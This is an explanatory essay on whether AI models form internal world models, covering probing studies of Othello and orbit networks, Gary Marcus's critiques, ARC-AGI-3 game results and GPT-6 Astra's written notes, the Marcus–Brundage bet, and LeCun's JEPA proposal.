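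Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Neighbouring bins therefore began as unrelated symbols, and training only partly taught the network which ones were close together. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

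Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Their reason was that Newton's laws need only the last two:

next ≈ 2 × now − before − GM × now / r³ × (Δt)²

Here "now" and "before" are positions relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is the time between observations. For example, suppose GM = 1, Δt = 0.2 and a planet has moved from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.02, 0.20). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.98, 0.20), which keeps it on a circular orbit.

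| Past positions available | How well a probe reads the force (R²) | How well a probe reads the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions the network seems to have fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and with only two it had to use something like the gravitational force. The ellipse gave better long-range predictions, so training the network only to predict did not favor Newton's law.

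The difference would matter if a rocket pushed the planet. An ellipse fitted to the old path would be wrong, but the rule based on force would still apply once the network had seen two positions after the push. The researchers expected the force-based network to handle unfamiliar cases better, but they didn't test this. They relied on probes and made no edits, so they didn't show that the network used the force in its predictions. Restricting it to two positions was also a hint from people who already knew the answer. That fits Marcus's complaint that developers make too little use of prior knowledge, though it was a much smaller hint than building in Newton's laws would have been.

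### Marcus's essay on world models

Marcus argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025) that language models lack world models and that this explains many of their mistakes. He defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of things in some part of the world. He wrote that even an ant has one, since it tracks its position as it wanders and can return directly to its nest.

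Marcus called the Othello finding the only solid result he had seen showing that a generative system reliably maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity. He didn't discuss the taxi study, and the orbit study came out a month later. Most of his evidence came from conversations with chatbots, especially about chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to play illegally after as few as four moves. Marcus contrasted this with Stockfish, a leading chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit record of the board. In August, after GPT-5's release, Marcus wrote that the problems he had described remained.

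Some readers replied that people occasionally make illegal moves too, and that this doesn't show they can't reason. Marcus had partly anticipated this, writing that no experienced player would try to jump a queen over a knight. But an illegal move doesn't show whether a model has no internal board or only a partial or faulty one. We can find out only by looking inside the model. The Othello network trained on championship games chose illegal moves 5% of the time, yet a probe could read more than 90% of its board.

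Others asked why Marcus hadn't proposed a benchmark to measure progress. Chess now has one, called ChessBench. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a summary written by Claude and posted in July, reports that leading models still lose track of the board and sometimes make illegal moves. That supports Marcus on reliability, at least for the models of that summer.

His broader claim that proper world models don't emerge from training is harder to defend. The Othello network developed a world model that nobody had designed, and it updates that model after every move. Studies published in 2024, including one by Adam Karvonen on chess and one by Alex Spies and colleagues on mazes, had also reported world models in small transformers. Marcus could reply that these networks learned one simple, fixed world from huge amounts of data, whereas a language model has to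 model everything at once.

### Inside language models

Training a small network to predict sequences can produce a usable world model, a patchy one or hardly any, depending largely on the training data and how the network receives them. We can't infer from these results which of these a large language model has for a given subject. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The original result was therefore probably not a quirk of one small network, but these models also learned from thousands of games.

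Vafa and colleagues also tried o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the orbit problem. Each model received 450 positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces. These models can state Newton's law. The test shows that they failed to recognise where it applied, much as other models failed to use what they knew about car washes.

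Marcus mentions a paper by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt that found a similar gap inside language models. The models represented simple facts from a text accurately, but their answers did not always reflect those facts. Marcus suspects that even the internal representations would become unreliable with more complicated texts. If the paper is right about simple texts, though, models sometimes answer wrongly because they fail to use correct information they have.

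*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's internal structure can predict when it will be right. In one task, the model has to decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sensible method is to check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, then combine the results. A $12 item passes the first check but fails the second if the range is $5 to $10, so the answer is "no". If researchers replace the activations that represent the second check with those from a question where the price passed it, the answer should change to "yes".

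The researchers found activations that behaved this way on familiar questions. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which made the model less accurate. To predict whether an answer was right, they transplanted the relevant activations into questions the model had already answered correctly and checked whether the new answer carried over. Across five tasks, this test separated right answers from wrong ones in unfamiliar cases better than the model's own confidence or ordinary probes did, by an average of about 14% on a standard measure.

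This suggests that a language model may have a sound method for a task but fail to apply it when the wording changes. Marcus is right that such a model is unreliable, but the failure doesn't show that it never had the method. The tasks were small, and the researchers had to know what method to look for. Nobody can yet do the same for a model's knowledge of a kitchen or a hospital ward. Outside researchers can't probe a model if the company keeps its weights private.

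Researchers who could read every activation might still miss some of the information a current model has about a situation. The Othello network had to keep the board in its activations because it could output only moves. A language model that acts as an agent can write the board down after every move, or write a program to keep track of it.

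## GPT-6 Astra's written models of unfamiliar games, and what they prove

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played dozens of games that came without instructions. As it played, it kept notes on where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Anyone can read these notes, whereas researchers needed probes to find the Othello board inside a network. Marcus saw the notes as support for what he had argued for years.

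### Games without rules or goals

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The game then waits for the next action. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

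Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level. So when ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean a typical person would finish them all.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

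S = (h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose a model finishes only the first three levels, matching people on the first and third but taking twice as many actions on the second. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 30%.

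This makes blind trial and error nearly useless. But only actions count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

### From 0.5% to 79%

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5%. A model that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would have scored 6.7%, so the leading models were failing almost immediately. They could apparently see the screen well enough. When researchers gave Opus 4.6 a hand-designed setup, its score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, though it stayed at 0% on another game.

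ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at 160 recorded attempts by two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model learned what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

Scores then rose very quickly.

| Tested | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
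| By September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

(The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard scores for November, the first of them in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and the second in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The other two November scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Fable's appears to be for an adapted setup.)

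The standard setup keeps only whatever notes the model writes in its visible replies, and discards its hidden reasoning after each turn. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own software to carry the hidden reasoning forward and to condense long conversations.

Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard setup. In the standard setup, it did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), possibly because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its working in the visible reply, which it keeps.

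Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models used different setups. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. For comparing models with people, though, the adapted setup seems more reasonable, because a person doesn't forget every thought they fail to write down.

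In that setup, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. But Astra cost much more than the human players. Its best standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 unpublished games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

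### Working through the notes

In a game code-named s5i5, the player clicks controls to turn a hub and lengthen or shorten coloured parts. ARC Prize quotes three of Astra's notes from the game.

| Note | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | This is level 8. The hub is in rotation position 2, and the part with colour 14 has length 1. |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | First extend part 8 to length 3, then retract part 10 to 2, then shorten part 8 to 1. |
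| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Click at these coordinates to shorten part 9, turn the hub or lengthen part 14. |

Suppose part 14 needs to have length 3, and each click changes a length by 1. The first note lists the part's current length as 1, so it has to grow by 2. The third note lists the control that lengthens it, so Astra should click twice at (59,11) and then change the record to `14=3`. If the part had started at length 2, one click would have been enough, and the note about the control would have been just as useful.

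This is very close to what Marcus means by symbol manipulation. The length of part 14 is a variable, 1 is a value, `14=1` binds that value to the variable, and `14+` is an operation that works whatever the current length.

Astra went further in another setup, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict where the guards would patrol, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. A neural network that writes and runs such programs is a neurosymbolic system in a straightforward sense. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

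### Whether the notes vindicate Marcus

On the day the results came out, Marcus wrote that it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product explicitly create and manipulate symbolic world models. One could reply that Astra is a trained network that learned to write such models without the built-in symbolic machinery he had recommended.

In 2020, though, Marcus had said that a successful network whose parts corresponded to symbol manipulation would be a victory for symbols too, "regardless of what the system's designers may have intended". By that standard, it doesn't matter whether engineers designed the notes or training produced them. He also anticipated a similar case, saying that a system that stores its experiences in separate memories and computes over them could contain variables and bindings even if people called it "neural". Astra reads its notes on the next turn and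 can act on them, so they are a working part of the system. If we count the network and its notes as one system, Marcus can fairly claim it as a victory for symbols.

The victory means little, however, because the standard is easy to meet. Any model that writes algebra or a computer program is using variables and values, and language models could do that years before they could play these games. ARC Prize had also seen other models write similar notes, though Astra's were more precise and contained more information. Symbolic notes alone therefore can't explain why Astra succeeded where the others failed, and it must also have been better at working out what to write in them.

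The notes don't show how it did that. Marcus's statement was about the parts of the network too, and he wrote that "we can't tell unless we look". OpenAI keeps Astra's weights private, so outside researchers can't look. They could test how much Astra relies on its notes by changing `14=1` to `14=2` between turns and seeing whether it clicks once instead of twice, though the screen also shows the part, so Astra might notice the mistake. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't include such a test. Astra also got its highest scores in the adapted setup, where much of what it carried forward was hidden reasoning, which may not look like the notes.

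The critics' reply has a similar weakness, because they can't be sure that nobody built symbolic machinery into Astra. OpenAI has published little about how the model works. ARC Prize gave Astra no tools in the standard setup, but acknowledges that a model could be using tools behind the company's interface.

If ordinary training did produce this ability, it would count against a more specific guess Marcus made in 2020. He expected efforts to bring causal methods into deep learning to fail without "some amount of innate constraint" on how a system represents causes. The same paper quotes a rival bet by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, that networks could use very different means to achieve the kind of symbolic computation people do. The small networks that learned variable binding from varied examples make Bengio's bet look plausible. Astra makes it look more plausible still, though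 no one can settle the question because of the secrecy around Astra.

### A solver with no neural network

A recent program called AlexNot shows how far built-in symbols can get without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tested it on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made up of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot generates many small programs, keeps and varies the ones that account for the examples most compactly, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. People can read every step of its reasoning.

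AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The combination seems to have helped, as Marcus would expect, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison isn't exact, because AlexNot's own score is for the public puzzles and AlexNot uses far less computing power. Case and Danger don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI. They only sketch a design for ARC-AGI-3, so AlexNot has no score on the games.

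### Problems that a program can check

Marcus mainly doubts Astra's robustness. He expected it to do best in verifiable domains, where a program can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Marcus had explained why before the model's release, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. A program can check a proof or a piece of code, and developers can easily generate huge numbers of practice problems whose answers they know to be correct. Nobody can do the same for a military strategy. He argued that people who inferred from Astra's skill at mathematics that it would be good at everything were committing the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

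ARC-AGI-3 is on the verifiable side of this line. The software can detect when a player has won, and a developer could write thousands of similar games for practice. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the tests. ARC Prize designed the unpublished games to differ from the public ones so that such practice would be less useful. It isn't known whether OpenAI trained Astra on games of this kind. If it did, Astra still had to work out the rules of each new game, but the skill might not carry over to problems that aren't games.

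Some evidence suggests that Astra's skill at modelling games carries over imperfectly to other tasks. In the ACED experiments on faulty systems, GPT-6 Astra passed less than half the time. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it fits the kind of weakness Marcus predicted and resembles the car wash mistake. In July, before Astra came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

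Marcus's distinction is useful, but a matter of degree. Many everyday tasks, such as getting a car washed, have a result that can be checked. They differ from games mainly because checking is slow and expensive, and a developer can't repeat the task a million times. If so, the boundary between them should move as developers find cheaper ways to simulate or grade such tasks. Marcus's best examples are problems that arise only once, such as improvising the air filter that saved the Apollo 13 astronauts, and ARC-AGI-3 contains no problems of that kind. ARC Prize makes a similar point about its own test, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

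### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has a bet on this question with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The grouping below follows their description of the tasks.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and when to laugh |
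| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts |
| | Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books |
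| | Write Oscar-quality screenplays |
| | Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery |
| | Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage would need a chance of winning above 91% (20,000 / 22,000) to come out ahead on average. AI can fail at only two tasks for him to win, so it would have to succeed at at least one of the books, the screenplays and the scientific discovery, with little or no human help. A panel of judges will decide, and it can consider what would be possible at a reasonable cost even if nobody has tried it.

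The day before Astra's results appeared, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved was "approximately zero". The next day, he wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them, and that he would like to see Astra try. He had earlier said he would be surprised if AI solved even five out of ten.

Marcus is a party to the bet, and his count looks too low. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game task, although its games are small and "almost any" video game would include large, fast ones. The proof task also looks achievable. The clarified terms require an AI to put 20 papers into checkable form, and the theorems and definitions in those papers are mostly in existing libraries already. That is much easier than doing the same for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Marcus's colleague Ernest Davis argued in the summer no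 AI could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has already helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Nobody seems to have tested a current model on all ten tasks under the terms of the bet, so the result is still open with a year to go.

### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner at New York University, agrees with Marcus that AI needs world models but wants to build them differently. He set out his plan in a talk to a robotics workshop on 12 November 2026, and NetEase published a Chinese translation of the talk as *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026). He said that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in a few hours, while self-driving systems trained on millions of hours of data still can't drive everywhere unaided. He thinks the teenager learns quickly because years of watching and handling things have taught them how the world works.

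LeCun wants machines to learn in a similar way, largely by observation. His designs, known as JEPA, learn to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every detail of the picture. A robot moving a cup would use such a model to predict where different pushes would leave the cup, then search for the sequence that ends closest to the goal. Davis and Marcus wrote rules for containers by hand, but nobody would write the rules of pushing for this robot, and its model wouldn't have to express them in symbols. LeCun argued that researchers shouldn't rely on language models alone to reach human-level AI.

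LeCun defined intelligence as the ability to find solutions to new problems without training for them. ARC-AGI-3 tries to measure almost exactly that, so Astra's results challenge doubts that language models can have this ability. LeCun could answer with his warning that developers can always train a system for a particular test. His case is stronger for robots, which have to deal with continuous movement and incomplete views instead of a grid that stays still until the next click. But language models are improving at robotics too. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics test called Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%.
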